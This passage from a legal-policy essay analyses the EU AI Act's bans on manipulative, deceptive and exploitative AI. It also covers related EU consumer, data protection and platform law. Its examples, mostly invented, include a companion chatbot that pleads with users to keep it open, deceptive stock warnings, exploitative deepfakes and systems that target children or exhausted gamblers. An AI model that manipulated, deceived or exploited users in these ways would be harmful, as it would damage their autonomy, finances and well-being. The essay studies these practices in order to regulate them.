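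Li and colleagues also worry that the Act leaves out answers that are accurate but misleading. The Commission's definition of deceptive techniques partly addresses this concern because it covers misleading as well as false information. A chatbot that truthfully lists a fund's three good years but omits its ten bad ones could therefore meet the definition.

Deepfakes are AI-generated or altered images, recordings or videos that falsely appear authentic. Under Article 50 of the Act, deployers must disclose that such material is artificial, and providers must make it detectable. The Commission stresses that the Article 5 ban is much narrower. It covers an unlabelled deepfake only if the deepfake also deceives people, distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

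An unlabelled deepfake video of a minister dancing would normally breach only the labelling duty, but one in which a bank's director tells customers to move their savings to a "safe" account could also breach the ban on manipulation. A label would make deception less likely but would not always protect the deployer. The Commission notes that deepfakes may distort behaviour even when labelled, for example if a frightened customer reacts to a familiar face before reading the label.

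### Age, disability and social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) covers "any" vulnerability, whether cognitive, emotional, physical or of another kind, but only if it is due to one of the three grounds. The system must also exploit the vulnerability, which the Commission interprets as objectively making use of it in a harmful way.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to **age** protects children, meaning everyone under 18, and older people. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI-powered toy offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The toy exploits their curiosity and desire for rewards, and a serious injury is likely. This example closely resembles the talking doll that critics found far-fetched in 2021.

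The Commission's other main example for children is a game that studies how each child plays and then gives personalised rewards at unpredictable moments to keep the child playing. It relies on children's weaker self-control and limited grasp of long-term consequences. The harm builds up through lost sleep, lack of exercise, poor concentration and worse school results. Many games have some of these features, so it will be difficult to decide when a popular game becomes a compulsive one. The Commission says only that the ban does not affect AI toys and games in general.

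Older people, even those without dementia, may find it harder to recognise a scam. The Commission's examples include AI systems that target them with deceptive personalised offers, unnecessary insurance or expensive medical treatments.

**Disability** means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, keeps someone from taking part in society on equal terms. A chatbot that offers mental health support to people with mental disabilities would exploit them if it used their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. An app that blind people cannot operate is inaccessible, but it does not exploit their blindness.

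Zhong and colleagues think the law should also cover systems that overlook a disability. They describe a chatbot that teaches social skills to autistic people but was trained on typical adult conversations. If it uses jokes and metaphors, some users may take them literally and act on them, with serious results. They propose keeping such products off the market unless the developer has adapted them to their users. The danger is real, but a complete ban suits deliberate or systematic exploitation better than poor design, which safety requirements can correct.

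**A specific social or economic situation** is the least obvious ground. The Commission interprets this as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, rather than something unique to one person. The recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. These situations are usually long-term, but temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may also count.

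A system can target these people without using their income or origin directly. The Commission's examples of exploitation include an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes. The ban does not cover targeting people by their phone model, the size of their city or how often they travel, because these reveal too little about whether they belong to a vulnerable group.

A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the provider or deployer knows about the unlawful discrimination and the serious harm it is likely to cause, and does not correct it. The same reasoning applies to incidental manipulation that a company discovers and does not correct.

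### Loneliness, grief and the choice between the bans

The Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" from the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience them and they are not specific to a social or economic situation. It does not mention grief, but the same reasoning applies. A system that exploits loneliness or grief, such as a companion chatbot, may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

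Loneliness can still matter under the second ban when it is linked to one of the three grounds. The Commission considers children especially likely to become attached to AI systems, and notes that scammers can exploit the isolation many older people feel. The ban may therefore protect a lonely 14-year-old or 80-year-old but not a lonely 45-year-old.

Some practices seem to fall under both bans, in which case the Commission would look at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. If the practice works regardless of people's age, disability or situation, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence, although regulators should still consider its effects on vulnerable people. If the system targets people because of one of these vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) applies. Cases where a system exploits the weaknesses of any other group belong under Article 5(1)(a).

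The invented cases below show how this would work, assuming that each also involves a distorted decision and significant harm.

| Practice | Likely ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shopping app flashes hidden images at all its customers | (a) | Subliminal technique |
| An insurance chatbot seeks out confused customers in their eighties | (b) | Age |
| A lender's system advertises to people because they have just lost their jobs | (b) | Economic situation |
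| A companion speaks in a widower's late wife's voice to keep him paying | (a) | Manipulative technique that exploits grief |
| A betting app sends offers when it detects that a user is exhausted | (a) | Manipulative technique that exploits a passing weakness |

The choice affects what a regulator has to show, because only Article 5(1)(a) requires a banned technique and an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says Article 5(1)(b) has no impairment test because the protected groups are already less able to make such decisions. The widower's case would therefore be harder to prove than that of the customers in their eighties, even if he lost more money.

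Article 5 itself does not make the two bans mutually exclusive. If a scam uses a cloned voice and also targets people with dementia, a regulator would be wise to investigate under both bans, in case the evidence for one is too weak.

### Weaknesses that belong to one person or one moment

Tegan Cohen's main criticism of the second ban is that it protects groups, while AI is increasingly able to find the weaknesses of individuals. The ban rests on the assumptions that people within a listed group are much the same and that everyone else can resist hidden influence. But a machine-learning system might detect that one healthy, well-paid adult spends recklessly after a quarrel, and target that person after the next one. Cohen also points to research on detecting tiredness and anxiety with neural networks. This technology could help keep drivers safe, but sellers could also use it to identify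 when someone is least able to refuse.

Cohen, writing about the 2021 draft, thought that adding people's social or economic situation would not affect her argument. It does not, because the provision would still rely on a list of groups. Parliament's 2023 version came closer to what she wanted by including a person's "known or predicted personality traits", as quoted by Zhong and colleagues. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed going further by covering psychological traits in general, including how suggestible someone is. The final text leaves personality out. It protects individuals as well as groups, but only if their vulnerability comes from one of the three grounds.

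The final version of Article 5(1)(a) better addresses Cohen's criticism because it is no longer limited to subliminal techniques. The Commission interprets manipulative techniques as including those that exploit psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and gives messages tailored to personal data as an example. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but when the manipulation is highly personal, the Commission lets them judge it from that individual's standpoint. This addresses much of Cohen's objection to legal standards based on an average person.

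Her criticism therefore still shows that the law protects individual weaknesses less, but no longer that it ignores them. The exhausted gambler has to rely on the ban that has more conditions, and on non-binding Guidelines to argue that his exhaustion matters at all.

Some of this difference is justified. Everyone has weaknesses, so if Article 5(1)(b) covered all of them, regulators would no longer have to show that manipulation had impaired an ordinary adult's decision. For example, if a bakery used an AI system to send offers to people who are usually hungry at four o'clock, only the harm condition would keep that system lawful. With a list of groups, companies also know whom they must take particular care not to exploit.

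Personal exploitation may be easier to prove than the text suggests. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that a system must first learn how a person can be exploited, which often involves intimate data. If the betting app's records showed that it rated a user as exhausted and sent him an offer a minute later, they would be strong evidence that it exploited his tiredness.

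## Distorted decisions and significant harm

Records showing that a betting app targeted an exhausted user would be good evidence of exploitation. To prove a breach of Article 5, an authority would also have to show that the system materially distorts people's behaviour, and that this distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm as a separate condition.

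In late 2024 the Dutch data protection authority asked the public for comments on both bans. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced next steps on Guidance on Manipulative, Deceptive and Exploitative AI systems*, respondents found "significant harm" and "material distortion" unclear, and also raised the distinction between harm to individuals and harm to groups. The Guidelines of February 2025 explain the terms in much more detail than the Act does, but they only partly resolve the problem of individual and group harm.

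### When influence becomes distortion

Under Article 5(1)(a), a system materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and they decide differently as a result. A chatbot that confuses a customer about insurance does not meet this test if she buys the policy she was going to buy anyway. Nor does a chatbot that persuades her to choose another policy by giving her a good reason, because it has not impaired her judgement. The European Commission interprets "appreciably" as a substantial reduction in the ability to decide, so a minor influence does not count.

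According to the Commission, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour to make an informed decision. The budgeting app that hides a customer's free overdraft clearly interferes with that understanding. Few users of a feed could understand how it may affect their behaviour, but an authority has to show that a technique reduced people's ability to decide, not merely that they lacked relevant knowledge.

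The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum calls a similar criterion in the definition of subliminal techniques highly subjective. But a changed opinion is not enough by itself, because Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision. A manipulative political chatbot that shifted people's opinions by ten points on a 100-point scale would meet this condition only if it led some of them to vote, donate or otherwise act differently, or was likely to.

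An authority can rely on either the objective of the technique or its effect. The objective differs from the "intended purpose" for which the provider offers the product. For example, the instructions for a shopping app that gets customers into debt will describe only how it helps them find clothes. To establish the objective, an authority would therefore look at design documents, hidden instructions and what the developers trained the system to maximise.

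Even a clear objective of distorting decisions may not be enough for the prohibition to apply if the technique does not work. A company might flash hidden images in the hope of selling bad investments, but if the images have no influence, nobody is likely to lose money because of them. This could be a serious defence, since the evidence that subliminal cues influence people is weak.

Article 5(1)(b) also requires material distortion, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' call for comments, *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (2024), assumes that this lowers the threshold because the system is already exploiting a vulnerability. This assumption fits the text. If a lender advertised to people who had just lost their jobs, an authority would have to show that exploiting their situation substantially changed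 what they did, but not that the advertisements confused them.

### The average person and the individual

The Commission takes much of its approach from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under that directive, an authority has to show that a practice is likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, but does not have to prove that it changed anyone's purchase. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors.

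Applying the same approach to Article 5(1)(a) is generous to regulators. The article refers to "causing" people to take a different decision, and the words "reasonably likely" apply only to the harm, so a company could argue that someone must actually have decided differently. The Commission's reading is still better, because the ban also covers placing a system on the market, which can happen before anyone has used it.

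When an AI system affects a group, the benchmark is the average member of the group it targets. If a betting app targets football fans, an authority should ask how an average fan would react. The authority uses its own judgement, helped by behavioural research where possible, and does not have to show that some minimum percentage of fans would give in. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A company therefore cannot defend a false countdown simply by arguing that a perfectly rational shopper would ignore it.

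The average person's view is less useful when a system treats everyone differently. Suppose a chatbot learns that a man is afraid of ending up bankrupt like his father, and uses that fear to sell him an expensive savings plan. The same message would not sway most customers. The Commission lets an authority take the individual's view in such cases, and also when a system harms a specific vulnerable group. The authority could then ask whether the chatbot was capable of undermining this man's ability to decide. It would rely mainly on the chat logs, because testing the message on other people would reveal little about its effect on him.

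### When harm is significant

The bans cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Physical harm includes damage to property, and financial harm can include losing access to financial services. Psychological harm is harder to measure and may build up for a long time before anyone notices. The Commission also warns that harms often combine. For example, an addictive app may cause anxiety, which may then cause insomnia. An authority that assessed each effect separately could underestimate the total harm.

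The Commission says that systems that encourage people to commit crimes, or to harm themselves or others, should count as reaching the threshold for significant harm. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below it. For cases in between, the Commission lists five factors, which the table illustrates with mostly invented examples.

| Factor | Points towards significant harm | Points away from it |
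|---|---|---|
| Severity | A serious injury | A bruise |
| Context and cumulative effects | A costly loan to someone already deep in debt | The same loan to someone with ample savings |
| Scale and intensity | Many people, each badly affected | A few people, each mildly affected |
| Vulnerability of those affected | A child who loses sleep for weeks | An adult who does |
| Duration and reversibility | Lasting depression | One bad evening |

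The Commission does not assign weights to the factors or require a minimum financial loss or a medical diagnosis for harm to count as significant. It recommends caution where the evidence is uncertain and the people at risk are children or belong to another vulnerable group.

Harm to people who never used the system also counts. Article 5(1)(b) mentions harm to "another person" but, unlike Article 5(1)(a), does not mention groups. The Commission still wants authorities to interpret the two bans consistently, because the recital refers to groups in connection with both. If a chatbot pushed isolated migrants towards violent extremism, an authority should consider harm to the people they might attack as well as to the migrants.

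### What a study can prove

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to an investment chatbot that uses a manipulative technique and 1,000 to a control version that is otherwise identical. In the first group, 300 people choose a ruinous fund, compared with 200 in the control group. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

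Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so about 200 of the exposed people would have chosen the fund anyway. If exposure deterred nobody, it changed the decisions of the other 100, a third of the 300 who chose the fund. The data do not show which people these were, because all 300 saw the same technique and made the same choice.

Exposure may also have put some people off. If 50 people rejected the fund because they found the chatbot pushy, the technique must have led 150 others to choose it, since 200 − 50 + 150 = 300. It would then have changed the decisions of half the people who chose the fund. Leaving chance aside, the share is therefore at least a third.

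Assuming that exposure to the chatbot deterred nobody from choosing the fund, the study alone implies a one-in-three chance that any one of the 300 people who chose it would otherwise have chosen differently. That would be weak support for a compensation claim if the court had to decide whether the chatbot had probably caused the claimant's loss. An authority applying Article 5 needs a plausible causal link and a reasonable likelihood of harm, and it does not have to identify the 100 people whose choice changed. The study is strong evidence that the technique leads people to make a bad choice. If a million similar people used the chatbot, about 100,000 more of them would choose the fund than if they had not used it.

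The Commission gives no minimum probability of harm, but one of its examples suggests that harm has to be likely only for some users, not for each of them. In that example, a well-being chatbot encourages excessive exercise, and it is enough that "certain users" can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm. On this reading, the company could not defend itself by arguing that harm is unlikely because each user has only a one-in-ten chance of changing their decision. If that defence worked, a system that reliably ruined one customer in ten could be lawful.

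More detailed data could narrow down who was affected. Suppose half the people in each group had recently lost their jobs. Among them, 200 of the 500 exposed people chose the fund, compared with 100 of the 500 controls. Among everyone else, 100 of 500 chose it in each group. The whole gap comes from people who had lost their jobs, and at least half of the 200 exposed people among them who chose the fund would otherwise have decided differently. The authority still could not identify which ones, but it would have good reason to investigate under Article 5(1)(b) as well.

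The gap alone does not prove a breach, because a chatbot that openly gave good reasons for taking a risk could produce the same result. The authority would also need evidence of impaired judgement, such as exposed participants being less able than the controls to describe the fund's risks. It would also need to know how much people stood to lose, which published experiments will rarely show. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, deliberately counted harmful outcomes that fall short of the Act's threshold.

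Authorities must also disregard harm from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is someone who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider does not know about. In a large randomised study, such events should be about equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in outcomes between them. They are much harder to rule out when an authority has only one person's history.

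### Three cases

The conditions lead to different results for three products that all influence people in questionable ways:

- A companion app for adults pleads with users who try to leave, especially late at night, and some become dependent on it.
- A shopping feed displays false warnings that items are about to sell out. These cost its five million users an average of €4 each per year in purchases they would not otherwise have made.
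- A health chatbot uses subliminal cues to help people stop smoking.

| Condition | Companion app | Shopping feed | Stop-smoking chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market or in use there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banned technique | Manipulative, if the pleas form a pattern | Deceptive | Subliminal |
| Impaired ability to decide | Likely for dependent users | Likely | Debatable |
| Different decision | Staying, or continuing to pay | Buying unneeded items | Smoking less |
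| Significant harm | Likely if dependence becomes severe | Unlikely if losses are evenly spread | Unlikely |
| Probable result | Banned if the evidence of harm is good enough | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

### The companion app

The Commission describes two companion apps that are designed to seem human and keep people engaged. One is banned because it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. The other falls outside the ban because it does not manipulate users in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

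The app in the invented case goes further because it pressures people who have already decided to leave. Each plea affects only a small decision, such as whether to talk for another five minutes. But someone who gives in every night may lose sleep and drift away from friends. For addiction-like behaviour, the Commission does not require the harm to appear at any particular time, as long as it is reasonably likely.

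Krook doubts that the Act will prevent such harm, since a chatbot can worsen someone's mental state over months or years through seemingly insignificant conversations. The law does cover accumulated harm, so Krook's doubts are more convincing as a point about evidence. A company can easily compare how long people stay when a chatbot pleads with them not to leave and when it says a polite goodbye. An authority would want to know whether people who had used the pleading version for six months slept worse or saw less of their friends than people who had used the polite one. None of the companion studies described earlier made that comparison.

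The company would probably argue that its heaviest users were lonely or depressed before they installed the app. This could weaken the evidence that the app caused the harm, but the harm would still be foreseeable, because a firm that sells companionship should expect lonely customers. Their vulnerability also makes a given harm more significant. Good evidence might include a long-term trial, or internal records showing that the company knew the pleas worked best on users who had complained that they could not stop using the app.

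If the dependent users were children, a violation would be easier to prove under Article 5(1)(b), which does not require showing that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission also describes humanlike systems that create unhealthy attachment in children, increase their anxiety and hinder their social development.

### The shopping feed

The false stock warnings are deceptive, and the company could measure their effect by switching them off for some customers. Users lose €20 million a year altogether, but hardly anyone would call one user's €4 loss significant.

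According to the Commission's Guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". If every user had to suffer significant harm anyway, it is unclear what difference the number of users could make.

The argument for adding up the losses starts from Article 5(1)(a), which covers significant harm to a "group of persons". Those words would seem unnecessary if every member had to suffer significant harm, because significant harm to one person is already enough. Kommerskollegium adds a practical reason, arguing that EU rules focus on measurable harm to individuals and overlook effects that become important only through repetition and scale.

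However, a group can suffer harm beyond the sum of its members' small losses. The Commission mentions deepfakes of particular people that also harm others of the same ethnic origin or gender. The reference to groups therefore has a purpose even if authorities do not add up trivial losses. The idea that scale matters also comes partly from environmental cases, since the Commission derives its factors by analogy with other EU laws and the two judgments it cites concern protected natural sites. Many small disturbances can together ruin a single nature reserve, whereas losses of €4 spread across five million people do not ruin any of them.

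The most workable interpretation is that scale can make harm significant if the harm to each individual is already substantial, but not if it is trivial. On this view, the shopping feed is outside the ban. Consumer law still gives its users some protection, because it prohibits misleading claims without requiring significant harm. It is less effective at addressing Kommerskollegium's concern about lawful design choices that are harmful only in combination.

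An average can hide serious losses. If 5 million users lose €20 million in total, the average loss is €4, but this could mean that everyone loses €4 or that 50,000 users lose €400 each and the rest lose nothing. A loss of €400 could be significant for someone who cannot pay the rent. An authority should therefore ask how losses are distributed and who suffers the largest ones. If the feed had learned to show its warnings mostly to people in debt, the case would look very different and might also fall under Article 5(1)(b).

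### The stop-smoking chatbot and other systems outside the ban

One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that helps people stop smoking. It uses a banned type of technique to change users' behaviour, and they may feel stressed or physically unwell while they try to quit. The Commission still places the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the long-term health benefits.

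The result is right, but weighing harm against benefits is a risky way to reach it. Neither Article 5 nor the Commission's list of factors mentions benefits, and a company could use the same reasoning to defend serious harm to a few users because its system helps many others. A safer argument is that brief, reversible discomfort is not significant harm. If the chatbot foreseeably drove some users into a mental health crisis, helping others stop smoking should not exempt it from the prohibition.

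Whether the chatbot distorts a decision is also debatable. If users have already decided to quit, the cues help them act on that decision. If they instead installed the chatbot for general health advice and do not know about the cues, it may be impairing a decision that is theirs to make, even though smoking less is good for them. That would be process harm, which is not enough for a breach.

The Commission gives two other examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. One is a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The other is a security course that sends employees fake phishing messages, which exploit their biases without their knowledge, to teach them to recognise real attacks. The course deceives people and changes what they do, but only briefly and for training. Both conclusions depend on how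 the systems are designed. If the music service kept playing bleak songs to a depressed teenager because he listened for longer, it would need a new assessment.

### How precautions affect the result

In explaining reasonable likelihood, the Commission stresses whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent or reduce it. But Article 5 itself has no general defence for companies that tried their best. Precautions therefore matter mainly because they can make harm less likely. If significant harm remains reasonably likely despite them, the company should not release the system.

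Suppose the investment company redesigns its chatbot and repeats the study. Now 220 of the 1,000 exposed people choose the ruinous fund, compared with 200 of the 1,000 controls. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 2 and is no longer statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the chatbot may still have a substantial effect. If the true gap is 2 points, about 20,000 more people in every million users would choose the fund. The company would need a larger trial before it could say much about whether the redesign had worked. With 10,000 people in each group, a 2-point gap would be statistically significant.

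Notices also need testing, because Krook points to growing evidence that labels telling people they are dealing with AI can make them trust a system more. A reminder that the companion is not human might therefore do little to help a dependent user. Removing the late-night pleas would address the cause more directly. The shopping company could keep its feed from showing warnings that do not match its stock records, and the health company could screen users for mental health problems before treatment starts.

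Taking care includes keeping records. The Commission notes that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in whose favour. If missing records always helped the company, it would have a reason not to keep any. Authorities should at least not treat missing data as evidence that a system is harmless.

What a provider can foresee also changes after release. Suppose the companion company's trials found no sign of dependence, but in the following year 300 users wrote to say they could not stop using the app at night. The messages would give the company a specific risk to investigate, even though they would not prove that the app was responsible.

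## Enforcement in the EU and the overlapping rules on design

If the companion company ignored the 300 messages about its app, any of those users could complain to the authorities. The outcome would depend on which authority took up the complaint and which law it applied. A breach of Article 5 can lead to larger fines than a breach of EU consumer, data protection or platform law, but is harder to prove. The other laws cover many of the same practices without requiring significant harm.

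### Who enforces Article 5

Each Member State enforces Article 5 through one or more market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market comply with the law. Member States had to designate them by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for AI systems that EU institutions use.

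The European Commission can intervene through its AI Office when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the AI system that runs on it. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 enlarged this role. In its proposal for the amendments, the Commission asked to be the only authority for such systems and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office is not an independent agency.

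The Commission would normally oversee ChatGPT, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the model. A small firm that runs its companion app on another company's model would answer to a national authority. That authority may have less money and fewer AI specialists than the Commission, although the evidence it needs is just as hard to gather.

A complaint goes through roughly these stages:

1. Anyone with reason to believe that a company has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the victim, so a relative or a researcher can do it too.
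2. The authority decides whether to investigate. It can demand documents and test the product.
3. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to change the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. For a chatbot, a recall can mean disabling it for existing users.
4. If the breach extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other Member States. In an Article 5 case they have 30 days to object to its measures, compared with three months for other breaches. If someone objects, the Commission has 60 days to decide whether the measures were justified.

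The Act does not entitle complainants to compensation or let them force the authority to act. According to the Commission, however, people can rely on the bans directly in national courts and ask for an injunction. The Act also amended the EU directive on representative actions, so a consumer organisation can sue on behalf of many users. An injunction would suit the companion's dependent users, because the organisation could stop the pleas without proving what each user had lost.

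### Fines and the enforcement record

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A large company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a small one with a turnover of €20 million up to €1.4 million.

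Companies just too large to count as medium-sized face the highest maximum fines relative to their size. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €35 million, or 35% of its turnover. The Digital Omnibus gave such companies the more lenient rule for some other breaches of the Act, but not for breaches of Article 5.

These figures are maximum fines. In setting a fine, an authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately or carelessly, and what the company did to reduce the harm. Precautions can lower the fine even if they fail to prevent the breach.

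It is unclear whether any authority had opened or decided a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026. National authorities must report to the Commission every year on prohibited practices and the measures they took, but the Act does not require them to announce each investigation. The best-known EU cases against manipulative design were brought under other laws.

The list of banned practices can also grow. Two bans on AI-generated sexual imagery took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after lawmakers adopted them. The Commission must review the list every year.

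### Consumer and data protection law

The AI Act leaves consumer and data protection law in force, so a company that complies with Article 5 may still be breaking those laws.

The European Commission describes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as a general safety net. It applies before, during and after a purchase, and to any trader that targets consumers in the EU. The directive prohibits misleading practices, which deceive consumers or leave out information they need, and aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. An authority does not have to apply the average-consumer test to practices on the directive's blacklist, such as rushing people into buying by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. The directive suits the shopping feed much better than Article 5, because each user's small loss of €4 a year would not matter.

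In practice, the directive has not prevented dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or pressure people into choices they might not otherwise make. According to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a study that the Commission published in 2022 found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The figure doesn't distinguish sites with one minor dark pattern from sites with many, but it still suggests that companies had little fear of the law. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network EDRi, blames the complex assessments that regulators have to make before they can call a practice unfair.

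The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data rather than its effect on decisions. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and has to use it fairly and openly. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including health data. The betting app that detects exhaustion could breach the GDPR by inferring users' condition without a valid basis, even if none of them placed a bet. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

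In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million on the grounds that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and did not check users' ages. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone. However, data protection law offers limited protection against manipulation, because a companion app with valid consent and good age checks could still send users pleading messages every night.

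### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An authority does not have to show significant harm.

Article 25 has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, which share users' content with the public, so it does not cover an ordinary online shop or a private chat with a companion chatbot. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. That directive covers almost everything a business does to sell to consumers, so it is hard to say how much Article 25 adds.

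The DSA also requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and the largest platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Platforms open to children must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and may not show them advertisements based on profiling. Small platforms are exempt from most of these rules.

Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can breach this duty with a poor assessment, even if nobody can trace harm to a particular user. That makes the DSA better suited than Article 5 to harm that is small for each person and spread over many people.

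### Cases on addictive design, and ChatGPT

The first addictive-design case that the Commission closed under the DSA concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos and let them exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. TikTok suspended the rewards programme and, in August 2024, made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. This removed a direct inducement to keep watching without the Commission having to prove its case.

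The Commission had opened a case over TikTok's main app two months earlier. That case is harder because it concerns features central to the product. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the DSA. It thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, especially children. By the end of August, it had told TikTok to change its design or face heavy fines, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Commission is also looking into Snapchat's design.

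In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for deceiving users with its blue tick, which they took as a sign of a verified account but anyone could buy. Of the reasons for the fine, this is the closest to a deceptive technique under the AI Act. But the Commission did not have to show that the blue tick had harmed anyone, for example by leading them to trust a fake account and lose their savings.

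On 31 August 2026, the Commission applied the DSA's systemic-risk duties to a chatbot for the first time by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had four months to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to children, mental and physical well-being, elections and fundamental rights. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface pointed out that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act, but thought the DSA could widen the scope.

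Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine does not bring it under Article 25 of the DSA, which bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms. If ChatGPT began pleading with users to stay, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk to their well-being, but it could use Article 25 only if ChatGPT also counted as a platform. A companion app with a million users would fall under neither rule, even if its users became dependent on it.

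The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, concluded in a May brief that the DSA's scope and enforcement were not enough to deal with harmful design. It wanted new consumer legislation to blacklist some manipulative, deceptive and addictive practices. Apple, Google and TikTok disagreed, arguing in submissions described in the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that existing EU law already addressed the harms. The companies are right that the laws overlap, but the companion app shows that they can still leave a gap.

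### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Member States have yet to take their positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act enters into force.

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) identifies enforcement as the main reason for the change. The Commission wants to pursue the most widespread infringements itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly. For those infringements, it could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

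Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including shops and companion apps.

An annex would make ten dark patterns unlawful in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on the list two days before the Commission published it. The list includes fake notifications, false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. For the shopping feed, an authority would need to show little more than that the low-stock warnings did not match the stock records.

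It is less certain that the list covers the companion's pleas. A companion that begs its user every night to stay is repeatedly trying to make him reverse a decision. But the company could argue that each goodbye is a new decision, to which the app objected only once. If that argument succeeded, an authority could still use the general prohibition. This would be easier than under the old directive, because the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so the authority could challenge pleas that take users' time rather than their money.

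The Commission could add patterns to the list without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also occur offline. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a dispute over whether the Commission should have the power, since only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law. The power would be useful against AI systems because they can find new tactics faster than the EU can amend its laws, but each addition would ban a practice outright without a vote on a new law.

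### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably expect to encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features but would have to let users turn them off.

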